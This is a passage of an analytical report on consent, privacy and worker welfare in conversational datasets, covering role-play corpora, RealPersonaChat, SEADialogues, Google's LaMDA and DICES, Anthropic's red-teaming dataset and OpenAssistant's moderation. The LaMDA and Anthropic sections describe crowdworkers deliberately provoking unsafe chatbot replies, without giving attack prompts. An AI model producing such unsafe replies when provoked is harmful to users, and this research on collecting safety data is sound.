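The best evidence on whether people reveal real details while playing invented roles comes from South Korea. For *When Crowd Meets Persona*, Cho, Lee and colleagues (2023) hired 11 actors to play characters they had invented, such as a "Hungry Sloth" who loves fantasy novels. Crowdworkers chose a character and started a conversation. The rules banned personal information, hate speech and questions about the other person's identity. The stated reason was that such content could cause harm if the team published the conversations or someone trained a model on them. This at least warned people that their conversations might be published, although the paper describes no consent form.

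The team interviewed four of the actors, and three estimated how closely their character resembled them. Two put the overlap at 50–60% and about 60%. The third said it rose from 40–50% to nearly 60%, partly because the actor changed to fit the character. When a partner asked whether this actor had been for a walk, the actor went for one to avoid lying. The resemblance also made the character easy for this actor to remember. The moderator who supported the actors wanted them to keep some of their own personality, because those who played someone very different were harder to understand and help.

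Three estimates of similarity are weak evidence about privacy. An actor who played a librarian shared the character's dislike of reading, which would not identify anyone. But people evidently base a role partly on themselves, and a project that lets them write their own characters should expect this. PersonaChat's random assignment of profiles is safer in this respect, though workers still have to make up whatever the profile leaves out.

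The crowdworkers in the Korean project had no role to play, so role-play protected the privacy of only one side of each conversation. One actor remembered a partner who seemed to work part-time in a library, and another partner who wrote of being lonely and alone for the holidays. Actors found gloomy or rude partners draining, especially when they had to stay in character and could not show annoyance. The moderator compared supporting the actors to a psychiatric consultation. The team let actors end an awkward stretch by pretending that hours or days had passed, and the moderator could penalise offensive crowdworkers. Actors in a project that uses role-play to protect privacy may therefore need more support than people writing as themselves.

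### RealPersonaChat and real profiles

Yamashita, Inoue and colleagues (2023) thought that playing a stranger made conversation unnatural. For *RealPersonaChat*, they instead had 233 Japanese speakers describe themselves in ten sentences and then chat in pairs about whatever they liked, which produced 14,000 conversations. Nagoya University's ethics committee approved the project. Before it began, every speaker agreed to publication, waived copyright and promised not to disclose personal information. The instructions for the profiles ruled out real names, addresses and phone numbers, including other people's.

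These terms are much clearer than PersonaChat's, particularly on publication. The ban on details about third parties would have protected Anna's name, though a speaker might not have realised it also covered her illness. The copyright waiver lets others reuse the text but does not settle whether a speaker can later have it removed, and the team describes no procedure for withdrawing data.

By March 2024 the dataset was public on GitHub, a site for sharing code and data. In a Japanese-language paper, also called *RealPersonaChat*, Yamashita, Inoue and colleagues (2024) report that they checked all of it for personal information and inappropriate remarks. Yet the example they print includes one speaker's home region, a child's school year and a hobby the speaker teaches, as well as the other speaker's city of origin. An acquaintance might recognise a speaker from these details combined, even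 though they include no name, address or phone number.

The file also gives each speaker's gender, age band, education, employment status and region, along with scores from five personality questionnaires. Speakers took part in about 120 conversations on average, and the file attaches their profiles to each conversation. Anyone can therefore collect roughly 1,800 messages by the same person, which makes the dataset pseudonymised at best.

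Yamashita and colleagues acknowledge much of this. They warn users not to identify speakers, note that some speakers may not want others to infer their personality, and call for guidelines against using the data to impersonate someone. Researchers soon took an interest in inferring personality. *Enhancing Personality Recognition in Dialogue*, as its title begins, appeared in January 2024 and describes RealPersonaChat as a close match for its aim of detecting personality from conversation. Impersonation is also plausible. *User-Specific Dialogue Generation with User Profile-Aware Pre-Training Model and Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2024) aims to reproduce real users in a dialogue model, in the hope of simulating discussions among large numbers of people.

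A single conversation may reveal little about a speaker's personality to a casual reader. When Yamashita and colleagues asked readers to rate a speaker on five standard traits, the ratings barely matched the speaker's own answers, with a highest correlation of 0.17 (1 would be a perfect match). A program that can search all 1,800 messages might reveal more, since the same team found phrases that people with high or low scores on particular traits tended to use more.

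### What role-play does to a conversation

To find out what is lost when people play invented roles, Yamashita and colleagues compared their dataset with JPersonaChat, a Japanese version of PersonaChat in which people played translated characters. Three outside readers rated 30 conversations from each dataset.

| Measure | Invented profiles (JPersonaChat) | Real profiles (RealPersonaChat) |
|---|---|---|
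| Nouns that also appear in the speaker's profile, whole dataset | 14.6% | 2.6%, adjusted for profile length |
| Satisfaction, out of 5 | 4.03 | 4.29 |
| Coherence, out of 5 | 4.34 | 4.39 |
| Informativeness, out of 5 | 4.10 | 4.09 |
| Readers who picked the right profile from two | 82% | 61% |

People seem to work an assigned character's details into conversation more than they do facts about themselves. The gap in the first row is probably exaggerated, because the real profiles were nearly three times as long and the team divided the real speakers' figure by that ratio to correct for it. This assumes that a profile three times as long would produce three times as many matching words. Without the correction, the figure for real profiles is about 7.6%, still well below the 14.6% for invented ones. Readers also recognised invented profiles more easily than real ones, which is consistent with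 this difference.

The difference in satisfaction is statistically significant but small, and role-play may not be the only cause, because conversations in RealPersonaChat were also more than twice as long and the same two people could talk up to 40 times. Coherence and informativeness were about equal. This evidence suggests that invented roles make conversation somewhat more artificial but not bad.

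The PersonaChat conversations were also useful for training. Zhang and colleagues had workers rate how engaging several chatbots were on a five-point scale. The best one trained on PersonaChat scored 3.88, the best one trained on film subtitles or Twitter scored 2.22, and human partners scored 4.25. These chatbots were primitive by current standards, but the comparison shows that a privacy safeguard need not make the data worse than text written for other purposes.

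The narrower range of topics may be the greater loss. Zhang and colleagues describe PersonaChat as particularly strong on how strangers begin a conversation. The main themes in the Korean project included daily routines, food, music, holidays and travel. Someone playing a character has no real landlord to write to or diagnosis to understand, so these datasets contain little of what people ask a chatbot to help with. A project could assign a character with a housing problem, but the worker would have to imagine what that person would ask.

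### SEADialogues

In *SEADIALOGUES* (Al Kautsar, Candra and colleagues, 2025), four language models rather than people wrote 32,000 conversations in eight Southeast Asian languages, including Thai, Javanese and Tamil. The team started with 100 topics and used another model to draft scenarios and characters with blanks for local details. The team then filled the blanks with places, foods and other items suited to each culture. A model wrote each conversation from two scenarios and two named characters.

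The team took the names from lists it compiled from public sources, such as registries of common baby names. Al Kautsar and colleagues note that a name could still match a real person's by coincidence. This carries little risk, because the match would not make the conversation true of that person. Name lists are also safer than asking a model or a worker to think of a name, since either might give a real person's name along with real facts about that person.

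The people who needed protection were therefore the annotators, who rated the conversations for qualities such as fluency and cultural relevance. They agreed that the team could publish their annotations "in an aggregated form (e.g., scores)" without identifying information. The published paper combines the annotators' scores into averages, which it gives for four of the languages. The project's public code repository also includes the human evaluation results, according to SEACrowd's *SEADialogues*, but that description does not specify whether they are averages or individual annotators' scores.

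Publishing each annotator's scores separately would go beyond what the annotators agreed to, even without names. The team hired only three annotators per language, through its own contacts, so a colleague might guess who gave which score. The harm would be slight, since a fluency score reveals almost nothing about the person who gave it. The team could have avoided the doubt by specifying in the consent form whether it would publish averages or individual scores.

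Machine-written conversations could also sound unnatural. On a scale from 1 to 3, human annotators gave the best model's Thai conversations 2.15 for naturalness, while an automated judge gave the same model 2.98. Human annotators gave Javanese conversations by Llama 3.1, an openly available model, just 1.02. These models date from 2024, and current ones would probably do better. The gap between the human and automated scores is a reason to keep native speakers involved, even if they no longer write the conversations.

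### Leaving out sensitive topics

The team also chose the topics by hand to avoid violence and other sensitive matters, and had people review the scenarios and correct unsuitable ones before any model wrote a conversation. On this basis, Al Kautsar and colleagues judge harmful material very unlikely. That is plausible, but the seven criteria that annotators used for the finished conversations did not include harmfulness. Choosing safe topics reduces the need to check for harm but does not remove it, because a conversation about childhood television can still contain an ethnic stereotype, and what people find offensive varies across the six countries.

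The ban could also leave a gap in training, because a model that had seen only cheerful talk about food and festivals might respond badly to someone describing violence at home. Al Kautsar and colleagues did not train a model on their data, so they provide no evidence either way. Neither PersonaChat nor RealPersonaChat compared a model trained with sensitive topics against one trained without them. The risk depends on the developer's other data, because a model also learns about difficult subjects in pre-training and from other conversations. It would be greatest in languages with few other datasets, including several of those in SEADialogues.

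A project does not have to avoid difficult subjects in order to protect contributors. IMPACTeen, a Polish dataset by Szczęsny, Mieleszczenko-Kowszewicz and colleagues (2026), contains 1,021 short texts, mostly dialogues, in which someone usually tries to pressure or persuade a teenager. In one, a mother shames her son for wearing ripped jeans to school. A language model wrote the texts, and people edited 563 of them to make them more realistic. The team collected no private conversations and recruited no minors, relying on 18- and 19-year-olds for a teenage view. (Datasets of emotional conversation keep sensitive material from real people because their purpose requires it.)

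Szczęsny and colleagues caution that invented scenes cannot show how often such pressure occurs in everyday life, and that young adults do not fully represent teenagers. Annotators also described in their own words what might happen to a teenager who gave in, and some may have drawn on experience. The team published each answer separately, under the annotator's code and group, and dedicated the answers to the public domain. Each group has only five people, and each person annotated more than 200 texts, so these written answers may need a closer privacy check than the invented conversations.

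## Google's LaMDA and DICES: two consent forms and a request for unsafe conversations

Invented roles and safe topics keep hateful or sexual material out of conversations, and so out of the dataset. But a developer needs such material to learn how its chatbot behaves when provoked. Google collected it for LaMDA, a family of chatbot models it described in 2022, and drew on that collection for DICES, a dataset it released in 2023. The people who wrote the conversations agreed to very different terms from those who later rated them.

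### Why the content rule reverses

To make Google's LaMDA model safer, Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues (*LaMDA*, 2022) collected about 8,000 conversations between the model and participants in the United States. These came in three kinds. In natural conversations, participants could talk about anything. In sensitive ones, they opened with a subject they considered controversial, inappropriate or uncomfortable. In adversarial ones, they tried to provoke an unsafe reply and could raise subjects they would not feel comfortable discussing in real life.

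Three crowdworkers then judged each of the model's replies against a list of forbidden content, including slurs, explicit sexual descriptions, instructions for violence, and personal information that could enable identity theft. The team used these ratings to train LaMDA to score its own draft replies and discard the unsafe ones. The raters found 41,810 of the 48,348 replies safe, so roughly one in seven broke a rule.

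A model cannot learn to recognise unsafe replies from polite conversation alone, so the LaMDA team reversed the usual content rule. In the Korean role-play project, a moderator could penalise crowdworkers for being offensive, but in an adversarial LaMDA conversation, people did the job well if they drew an offensive reply from the model. The restrictions applied to the model's replies and hardly at all to what people typed. The team also could not filter out hateful text to protect writers and raters, because that would have removed the examples it needed.

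The rule on personal information stayed the same. The instructions for all three kinds of conversation told participants to reveal nothing real about themselves. This rule would have kept Ruth's email address out of the data but not her sister's illness, because it did not mention other people.

Asking participants for unsafe conversations also makes it more important to tell them who will read the transcripts. Someone who types a racist question to test a chatbot could look racist to a reader who hasn't seen the instructions.

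### What the LaMDA writers agreed to

Thoppilan and colleagues summarise the writers' consent form but do not reprint it. The form described the study's purpose, stated that taking part was voluntary and that people could withdraw at any time, and included Google's privacy policy. The team warned the writers that the chatbot had no safety filters and might produce inappropriate replies, and let anyone uncomfortable with this end the session.

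The team told participants in adversarial conversations that they were in a safe environment, where nobody would attribute their words to them. It also told writers that Google would use the data only for training and evaluation, and that the datasets "would not be released externally". This statement about publication was much clearer than what the PersonaChat workers seem to have received, and it may well have led people to write more freely.

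The right to withdraw is less clear. The summary does not distinguish between stopping participation and withdrawing data, and the way the team de-identified the data may have prevented people from withdrawing it. The team could not tell which answers to an optional demographic survey came from people who had attended several sessions, so it counted those people more than once. If it separated the conversations from their writers just as thoroughly, it could not have found one person's conversations to delete.

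### The DICES consent form

Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *DICES Dataset*, wanted to study how people from different backgrounds disagree about what is safe. They recruited 173 people in India and the United States to each rate a portion of 990 conversations, and 123 people in the United States to each rate all 350 conversations in a second set. The paper reprints the raters' consent form in full.

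The purposes are broad. They include developing and testing Google's current and future technologies, products and services, producing statistics, improving accessibility, and contacting the rater about similar projects. Nothing in this list would tell a rater that the task involved judging offensive conversations. (Under European law, consent to purposes this general might not count as specific.)

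The form treats data differently depending on whether it identifies the rater. Google may keep, use or share de-identified data "for any purpose and without limitation", explicitly including making annotations or conversations public. It may keep personal information for as long as the listed purposes require, but one of these is developing future products, so there is no practical end date. Google may share names, email addresses, video and demographic details internally, and may pass identifying data to affiliates and contractors that need it. Raters also agree that Google may process their data in countries where they have fewer rights, which is particularly relevant to raters in India.

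Raters may withdraw "at any time during the Study without any penalty". After the study, they can email Google to ask it to delete their personal data. The email must include enough detail for Google to find the data, such as the date and time. Google may still keep anything that does not identify them, so it could delete a rater's name and keep every rating. Google also released DICES under a licence that lets anyone copy, modify and repost it.

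Raters might also assume that "de-identified" means more protection than it does. According to TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning software project, the public files give each rater's code, age group, gender, race and education, and the smaller set adds the time of every rating. Someone who knew that a colleague had done this work might recognise the combination and could then read that person's judgements on all 350 conversations. The data is therefore pseudonymised. The team did leave out the survey answers on sexual orientation and disability.

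The consent form allowed Google to publish de-identified data of any kind, but the survey's introduction makes the terms harder to interpret. It said the team would share raters' answers "in the aggregate" with Google, and potentially in a publication or data release, so a rater could reasonably have expected Google to publish only totals. However, it also explained that a rater code would link survey answers to ratings.

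### Where the published conversations came from

The DICES raters did not write the conversations they rated. Aroyo and colleagues took them from a collection of 8,000 conversations containing 48,000 turns, and cite the LaMDA paper for how Google collected it. The public files contain both the conversations and the ratings. The reprinted consent form covers only the raters, and Aroyo and colleagues do not report asking the writers for new permission.

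The two papers therefore conflict. According to the LaMDA paper, Google told the writers that it would not release the datasets externally, but according to the DICES paper, Google published 1,340 conversations from the same collection. The assurance, as Thoppilan and colleagues report it, had no exception for samples or de-identified text.

This does not prove that Google broke a promise to any particular writer. It may have gone back to the writers for permission, or chosen conversations from sessions held on different terms, without reporting either. The raters' form mentions publishing "conversations", which raters did not write, so Google may have adapted it from a form for people who did. But neither paper shows that the LaMDA writers agreed to such terms. The DICES conversations also have at most five turns, while Google asked the LaMDA writers for five to ten exchanges, and Aroyo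 and colleagues do not explain this small difference.

It is also unclear who the writers were. Thoppilan and colleagues call them crowdworkers in the main text, but describe a mix of employees, employee volunteers and crowdworkers in a footnote, and attribute the adversarial conversations to "expert analysts" in the discussion. In an appendix, they mention 106 volunteers and 20 crowdworkers. Aroyo and colleagues refer only to "human agents". This matters because a safety specialist at Google might have agreed to publication as part of the job, whereas a crowdworker probably had only the consent form to rely on. An employee may also have found it harder to refuse.

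The privacy risk is probably low. The public files have no codes identifying the writers, so a reader cannot easily collect one person's conversations, which is possible with RealPersonaChat. Aroyo and colleagues state that the data contains no personally identifiable information, but they do not describe checking for it. However, the writers were given an assurance about who would read their conversations, and removing names does not fulfil it. Google could have asked the writers for consent again or, if it could no longer reach them, commissioned new conversations for publication.

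### Anthropic's 2022 dataset

Anthropic collected similar material at about the same time. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes 38,961 attempts by 324 crowdworkers in the United States to get a chatbot to behave badly. Anthropic told the crowdworkers from the start that it might release "unattributed transcripts" and warned them not to include personal information about themselves.

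Before publishing, the team weighed the benefits against the risks. Other researchers could use the transcripts to build safety classifiers, but someone could also use them to train a deliberately harmful model, and reading them could upset people. The team chose to release them but regretted deciding largely on its own, without a neutral forum for discussion.

The team's privacy measures were modest. It used a pattern-matching filter to remove conversations containing items such as street addresses, phone numbers and passport numbers. Ganguli and colleagues acknowledge that some personal information may remain, and they kept the unfiltered data. The published transcripts are "unattributed" only in the sense that they have no names. Each carries a code for its writer, and about 50 people wrote roughly 80% of the transcripts, an average of more than 600 each. The team offered only its contact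 details to people who wanted to withdraw consent.

Anthropic did more to protect people from the content itself. The team interviewed specialists who had worked on the safety of content moderators, then described in the instructions the kinds of material people might see. Writers chose their own topics and could avoid any they found distressing. The team encouraged them to take breaks, limit their time on the task and alternate it with less harmful work.

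The team considered reading other people's transcripts riskier than writing them, so it gave that work to a smaller group that it was in touch with every day. These reviewers could preview a transcript and skip it. The team paid them by the hour, at least $20, because the specialists had advised that quotas add to the stress of harmful content. But most writers earned a fixed sum for each set of five conversations, so the breaks the team recommended cost them money.

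| Term | LaMDA writers (Google) | DICES raters (Google) | Anthropic's writers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publication | No external release | Google may publish de-identified data | Team may release unattributed transcripts |
| Stopping | At any time | At any time during the study | Free to decline further sets |
| Withdrawing data | Not explained | Personal data on request; Google may keep the rest | Contact the team |
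| Personal information | Reveal none about yourself | Google may share it internally | Include none about yourself; filter before release |
| Content warning | Chatbot has no safety filters | Reported, but not in the printed form | Specific kinds of content |
| Support | None described | None described | Advice on breaks and time limits |

Aroyo and colleagues write in their ethics statement that the DICES consent form included a warning that the conversations were adversarial and might be offensive, but the reprinted form contains no such warning. Raters may have seen one elsewhere, perhaps in the screening form that described their payment, but it would have been much less useful if they saw it only after accepting the work.

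Anthropic also asked its reviewers how the work made them feel, on a scale from 0 (not at all) to 4 (very). The averages were 0.31 for "upset" and 0.24 for "ashamed", and several people commented that they enjoyed the work. This evidence is encouraging but weak, because it comes from 49 responses by 15 people who had all kept doing the task, and the most distressed reviewers may have left before they were surveyed. Ganguli and colleagues report that writers also enjoyed the task, but give no comparable figures for them.

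### Protections in 2025

Later evidence is less reassuring. In *When Testing AI Tests Us*, Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2025) argue that provoking harmful replies carries a risk that reading them does not, because testers have to play a malicious person and help create the material. They cite research in which testers reported guilt, nightmares and intrusive thoughts, and more skilled testers felt worse about themselves.

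Insulting a program could hurt the person doing it. Pendse and colleagues point to a virtual-reality version of Stanley Milgram's obedience experiment, in which participants gave electric shocks to a simulated learner. The participants showed signs of stress although they knew she did not exist. The reaction was weaker, but still measurable, when she communicated only by text. The paper's comparisons with soldiers who have killed and with slaughterhouse workers are more distant, since a tester harms nobody.

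These findings need not contradict Anthropic's, because Anthropic's writers chose their own topics, while a professional tester may have to cover child abuse or suicide. The work may also have become harder. Pendse and colleagues suggest that as programs take over routine testing, people could be left with the strangest and most disturbing cases.

Pendse and colleagues borrow their proposals from other professions. Actors use short routines to step out of a role, and testers could do something similar by keeping a separate account for the work and talking with colleagues afterwards about how it felt. Managers could vary the assignments and tell testers which safety improvements resulted from their work. The proposals are a reasonable starting point, but Pendse and colleagues did not try any of them with testers, so they remain unproven.

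The evidence on counselling comes from content moderators. In one study that Pendse and colleagues cite, moderators who talked to colleagues were less distressed, but those who used mental health services were no less distressed. People who seek counselling may be worse off to begin with, so this does not show that it fails. Some moderators also avoided counsellors for fear that they would report to the employer. Support should therefore be confidential and independent of the company, and contract workers need access to it as much as employees do.

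Confidentiality agreements can get in the way of such support. The DICES form prohibited raters from sharing any information that Google gave them during the study, with anyone, for five years. Read literally, this would stop a rater from describing a disturbing conversation to a friend or a therapist. Pendse and colleagues suggest that such agreements may not cover a worker's emotional experiences, but raters should not have to guess whether they do. A consent form could state that people may discuss how the work affects them and may describe the content in confidence to a health professional.

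Under Google's wellness standards for companies that supply content moderators, job descriptions should disclose sensitive content, and moderators who opt out, take wellness breaks or use counselling should not receive worse performance ratings as a result. These are better protections than either the LaMDA or the DICES paper describes, if suppliers follow them and apply them to everyone who sees such content.

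At least one worker who rated Google's AI products received no consent form and no warning of distressing content. Casilli (2025), in *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I'm Even Mentioned in It)*, quotes a September 2025 newspaper interview with the woman, who had done this work since March 2024 through the contractor GlobalLogic. Her job description did not mention moderation. She had to complete dozens of tasks a day, each within ten minutes, and described anxiety and panic attacks without any mental health support from her employer.

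One account cannot show how thousands of other raters were treated, and Google seems to have had special procedures for some material. Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers* reports that contractors could no longer skip questions outside their expertise, but could still skip harmful content that required a specific consent form. The woman's job title, "generalist rater", may explain part of the gap. If a supplier applies the wellness standards only to people it calls content moderators, a rater can see the same material without the warning, the opt-out or the counselling.

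## OpenAssistant: volunteers, a public dataset and community moderation

Unlike Google's raters, OpenAssistant's contributors were unpaid, and anyone could download the dataset they built. The project aimed to create an open alternative to ChatGPT, and LAION, a registered association in Hamburg, operated its website. Köpf and colleagues count over 13,500 volunteers. The first release, in April 2023, contains 161,443 messages in 35 languages. Models wrote only 8,576 of those messages.

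Volunteers wrote both sides of each conversation. One wrote an opening request as the "prompter", others wrote alternative replies as the assistant, and further volunteers continued from those replies, so each conversation branched into a tree. A finished tree had about eight messages, often written by several people who had never been in contact.

The volunteers were not paid, so they lost no money by refusing or leaving. This removes one of the main doubts about consent in commercial projects. Volunteers did earn points and places on a leaderboard, which may have kept some of them writing longer than they meant to, but that is a much weaker pressure than needing to pay rent.

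### What volunteers knew about publication

Köpf and colleagues write that users "were fully informed about contributing to a public dataset", but they do not reproduce the notice. (The paper also mentions informed consent, but there it describes how the assistant should warn people about dangerous activities.)

The project's publicity makes the claim plausible. LAION asked for help with "the largest and most open alternative to ChatGPT", and when it released the data, it announced that anyone could use all of it for free. Only volunteers who joined after the release could open the files before contributing and see exactly what strangers would see.

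A survey of 270 volunteers gives only indirect evidence of whether they understood what would be published. About 81% agreed that the website made it clear what to do and how to contribute messages to the training data, and 8% disagreed. But volunteers could understand how to contribute without realising that the file would show all their messages under one code. Nearly 96% were glad they had taken part, though the team recruited respondents through the project's chat server, where unhappy volunteers were less likely to be.

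The legal documents are less clear than the publicity. The wording below comes from a copy of LAION's *Terms of Service* on a website of the Colombian bank Bancolombia. The copy names LAION as the operator, but it is undated and may differ from the original in the project's repository. The same site has a copy of Open Assistant's *Privacy Policy*. That copy is probably faithful, because it matches the part captured separately in ToS;DR's *This service gives your personal data to third parties* and opens like LAION's *Privacy Policy* for its own website.

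The terms say that LAION uses all text "for scientific purposes, in particular for the optimization of the AI", but do not mention publishing it. The dataset's Apache 2.0 licence also permits commercial use, and *open assistant release* (Stanley, 2023) announced a model trained on the data, under the same licence, for "a wide range of uses including commercial". A volunteer who had read only the terms would have had no reason to expect commercial use.

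In its privacy policy, LAION promises not to pass personal data to third parties without explicit consent, apart from service providers such as hosting companies. If the website's notice was clear, LAION could reasonably argue that volunteers gave that consent for what they wrote about themselves, because they knew they were writing for a public dataset. The argument doesn't cover other people they wrote about, such as Ruth's sister Anna.

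### Banned content, age and withdrawal

The terms prohibit entering text that leads to "pornographic, violence-glorifying or paedosexual content", or to content that violates the personal rights of third parties. Volunteers must also obey the laws of Germany, the United States, Great Britain and wherever they live, and LAION reserves the right to file a criminal complaint against anyone who breaks these rules. The threat of a complaint may deter someone from posting child-abuse material, but the requirement to obey all these laws is less useful as guidance, because hardly any volunteer could check a message against the criminal law of three or four countries.

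Only the clause on third parties clearly protects someone like Anna. German law governs the terms and includes privacy among personal rights, so publishing a named vet's diagnosis could well violate those rights. But because the clause begins with pornography, a volunteer asking for help with a letter would probably not realise that it could apply to her message.

OpenAssistant's content rules were the opposite of those for LaMDA's adversarial conversations. Its guidelines told prompters not to try to break the assistant's rules, and not to make requests it could only refuse. This kept volunteers away from disturbing material, but also meant that the data would contain few examples of refusal.

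The privacy policy describes the service as meant for adults and bars people under 16 from sending personal data without a parent's consent. Registration required an email address or an account on the chat service Discord, so a child under 16 who signed up without that consent would have broken the rule by registering. Neither the policy nor the paper describes an age check.

The policy's section on withdrawal mostly restates the GDPR, and people send their requests by email. The policy gives a legal basis only for handling enquiries, not for using volunteers' messages, so volunteers could not tell from it whether they could withdraw consent or only object.

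The policy also repeats the GDPR's research exception to erasure, and LAION could try to invoke it because it had described all its uses as scientific. The argument would be weak against a single volunteer's erasure request, since a dataset of 161,443 messages would be just as useful without hers.

In their author statement, Köpf and colleagues accept responsibility for any violation of rights and promise to remove affected data when needed. This would help Anna more than it would help a volunteer who has only changed her mind.

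### From guideline to deletion

Suppose Ruth had typed her message about Anna's flat on the OpenAssistant site. The guidelines encouraged prompters to ask questions that "reflect real-life situations and needs", as hers did, and had no rule against including personal information in prompts. People playing the assistant had stricter rules. They could not reveal private information about third parties or ask for details that would identify the user, although they could ask for an occupation or country of residence if it was relevant.

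The project was more careful with data from elsewhere. LAION required that any outside dataset added to OpenAssistant contain no personal information about private individuals, such as medical information. The prompters' guidelines lacked this rule, which would have required Ruth to leave out her sister's illness.

Her message would then have gone to other volunteers for review. Under the settings listed in the paper, which changed over time, each opening message and reply needed three reviews. Reviewers decided whether the message was spam, rated its quality, and could apply the labels below.

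| Label | Definition in the guidelines | Ruth's message |
|---|---|---|
| Contains PII | Identifying information that is not public and could reveal the user or a private third party | Applies to the email address; a reviewer could miss Anna |
| Hate speech | Prejudice towards a group that the law protects in Germany, the UK, the US or the reviewer's country | Does not apply |
| Sexual content | Contains or requests sexually explicit content, such as descriptions of sexual acts | Does not apply |
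| Not appropriate | For a prompt, lacks a clear request | Does not apply |
| Violent to harmless (a scale) | Describes explicit violence, or glorifies, encourages or plays it down | Harmless |

The definition of personal information is better than a pattern-matching filter because it covers indirect identifiers and third parties, but its exception for public information is a weakness. A town's only vet is likely to have a public website, so a reviewer might reasonably conclude that "the only vet in Thornmouth" reveals nothing private, even though the connection between the vet and the illness is private. The hate speech label has a different problem. It depends on the law where each reviewer lives, so two careful reviewers could correctly give different answers.

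At the listed settings, the software asked reviewers for the full set of labels on every opening message and every assistant reply, but on only one in ten of the prompter's later messages. For the rest, reviewers had to complete only the mandatory labels, and Köpf and colleagues do not specify whether these included personal information. The lighter review is unfortunate here because follow-up questions tend to draw out personal details.

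Messages labelled as inappropriate or as containing personal information, hate speech or sexual content went to volunteer moderators. Users could also report a message directly. Moderators had a private leaderboard called the Trollboard, which ranked users by their negative labels, reports and down-votes, so they could check the most troublesome accounts first. They could delete one message or everything a user had written. The software also automatically deleted any reply that received more than four red flags, and abandoned the whole conversation tree if the flagged message was the opening one.

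Deleting a message also removed everything below it, because a reply makes little sense without the message it answers. If a moderator deleted Ruth's opening request because it contained an email address, every reply would have been deleted too, including ones that took an hour to research. Köpf and colleagues do not describe any way for moderators to remove the address and keep the rest. The prospect of losing the replies gives a moderator some reason to leave a minor disclosure in place.

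Community review cost almost nothing, worked in dozens of languages, and used people who could understand a sentence in context. But at least three strangers would have read Ruth's message before anyone removed it, so this kind of review can keep private details out of the published dataset but can't hide them from the reviewers. Of the volunteers who answered the survey, 89.1% identified as male and the median age was 26, which may have affected what reviewers considered hateful or harmless. The guidelines contain no warning that reviewers might see distressing material and no advice on coping with it.

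The process also let through some messages that reviewers disliked. In one published tree, visible in the data viewer on Hugging Face, a question about protecting employees from a dominant employer has a reply about where to keep a piece of computer code. Every reviewer who rated whether the reply failed the task said that it did, and its average scores were 0.33 for spam and 0.5 for "not appropriate", yet it passed review. The reply is harmless, but its acceptance suggests that a message could pass even when half its reviewers objected.

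### What happened to deleted messages

Köpf and colleagues explain that the project kept deleted messages in its database, marked them as deleted, and did not export them for training. This is normal practice on a discussion site, where moderators may need to review a decision. But deletion did not erase the text, which matters to a contributor who wants her words gone.

The project also published many of these messages in a separate file. According to OpenAssistant's description of the first release, the file holds messages that were deleted or that failed review, commonly because of low quality or a wrong language tag, although Köpf and colleagues describe them as "filtered out as spam". The description makes no exception for messages that moderators deleted for containing personal information or sexual content.

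Figures from the second release, which covers the period up to November 2023, suggest there was no such exception. The complete file in OpenAssistant's *Open Assistant Conversations Dataset Release 2 (OASST2)* has 208,584 messages, of which 189,288 were accepted. The difference, 19,296, is exactly the number of messages in the spam file. Unless the team had already removed the most sensitive messages from both files, it published everything its moderators and reviewers had rejected.

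OpenAssistant describes the file recommended for training as free of spam and deleted messages, but its own statistics for that file include 4,376 deleted messages. The deletion labels may be out of date, or the description may be wrong. Developers who want to exclude deleted messages should filter the file again, which is easy because each record shows whether the message is marked as deleted.

Rejected messages are useful to researchers, who can train a moderation classifier on them or study what the community objected to. The PRISM dataset also includes flagged text, unfiltered. The main risk comes from the labels, because the published records include the reviewers' average score for personal information, and anyone can sort by it to read the most revealing messages first. The OpenAssistant team could have avoided this by leaving messages with a high score out of every file. Open Assistant's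 *oasst data* describes an export tool that could already select messages by user, deletion status or spam status.

Each record also carries a code for its writer and the time of writing to a fraction of a second. In the tree about employers, one person wrote two of the assistant's replies and, as the user, asked for an explanation suitable for a dog. Anyone can use that person's code to gather their other messages. A small number of volunteers wrote a large share of the dataset, so some of these collections must be long. If the daily leaderboards showed usernames, someone who saved them could try to match the most active usernames to the most frequent codes. The dataset is pseudonymised, but giving each writer a new code for each conversation would have protected people better and made little difference to anyone training a model.

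### Testing the filter

To find out whether moderation worked, Köpf and colleagues used Detoxify, a free moderation classifier, to compare 3,422 deleted messages with 71,359 retained ones in English, Spanish, Russian, French and Italian. Detoxify's scores run from 0 to 1, but they report the averages as percentages.

| Category | Deleted | Retained | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 4.625% | 0.988% | 4.7 |
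| Obscene | 1.965% | 0.574% | 3.4 |
| Threat | 0.411% | 0.102% | 4.0 |
| Insult | 2.085% | 0.715% | 2.9 |
| Identity attack | 0.651% | 0.121% | 5.4 |
| Sexually explicit | 1.39% | 0.177% | 7.9 |

These percentages are mean scores, so they don't show how many messages were toxic. The mean of 4.625% for deleted messages could come from about one message in twenty scoring close to 100% while the rest score almost nothing, or from thousands of messages with slightly raised scores. Only the first pattern would mean that moderators caught seriously toxic material. The request to explain something to a dog scored 3.6% for toxicity, not far below that mean.

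Deleted messages tended to be more toxic than retained ones, most of all for sexual content. Köpf and colleagues conclude that this difference demonstrates the effectiveness of moderation. It does show that the deletions were not random, but effective moderation also has to catch most of the bad messages, and a comparison of averages cannot show whether it did.

Retained messages outnumbered deleted ones by about 21 to 1. If Detoxify's scores were true probabilities, about 160 of the deleted messages and about 700 of the retained ones would be toxic, so moderation would have missed four-fifths of the toxic messages. Detoxify is not accurate enough to support those numbers, since small scores on harmless text add up over 71,359 messages. Still, the published averages are compatible with moderation having missed most of the toxic messages.

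The average among deleted messages is low because moderators also removed factual errors, bad grammar and text pasted from ChatGPT, and because deleting a message also removed the replies below it, including acceptable ones. For this reason, Köpf and colleagues rightly caution that a program like Detoxify is not enough to decide which messages to exclude. The mix of reasons for deletion also makes the comparison an imprecise test of any one of them.

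The test also left out much of what the project published. It covered only finished trees, because moderation of the others was still under way, but the first release includes 52,159 opening messages that nobody had answered. The five languages account for over 83% of messages, but moderation was probably weakest in some of the others. The first release has only 72 messages in Persian and 19 in Slovak, so there can't have been many people to review them. Detoxify does not detect personal information, so the test provides no evidence on whether moderation protected anyone's privacy.

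A better test would have been for people who had not moderated the messages to count the disclosures, slurs and explicit passages in a random sample of those retained. A few thousand messages would have been enough for a useful estimate. The paper reports no such count, though it acknowledges that unsafe content may remain and recommends using the models only for academic research, which the licence does not require.

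### Erasing a message that anyone may copy

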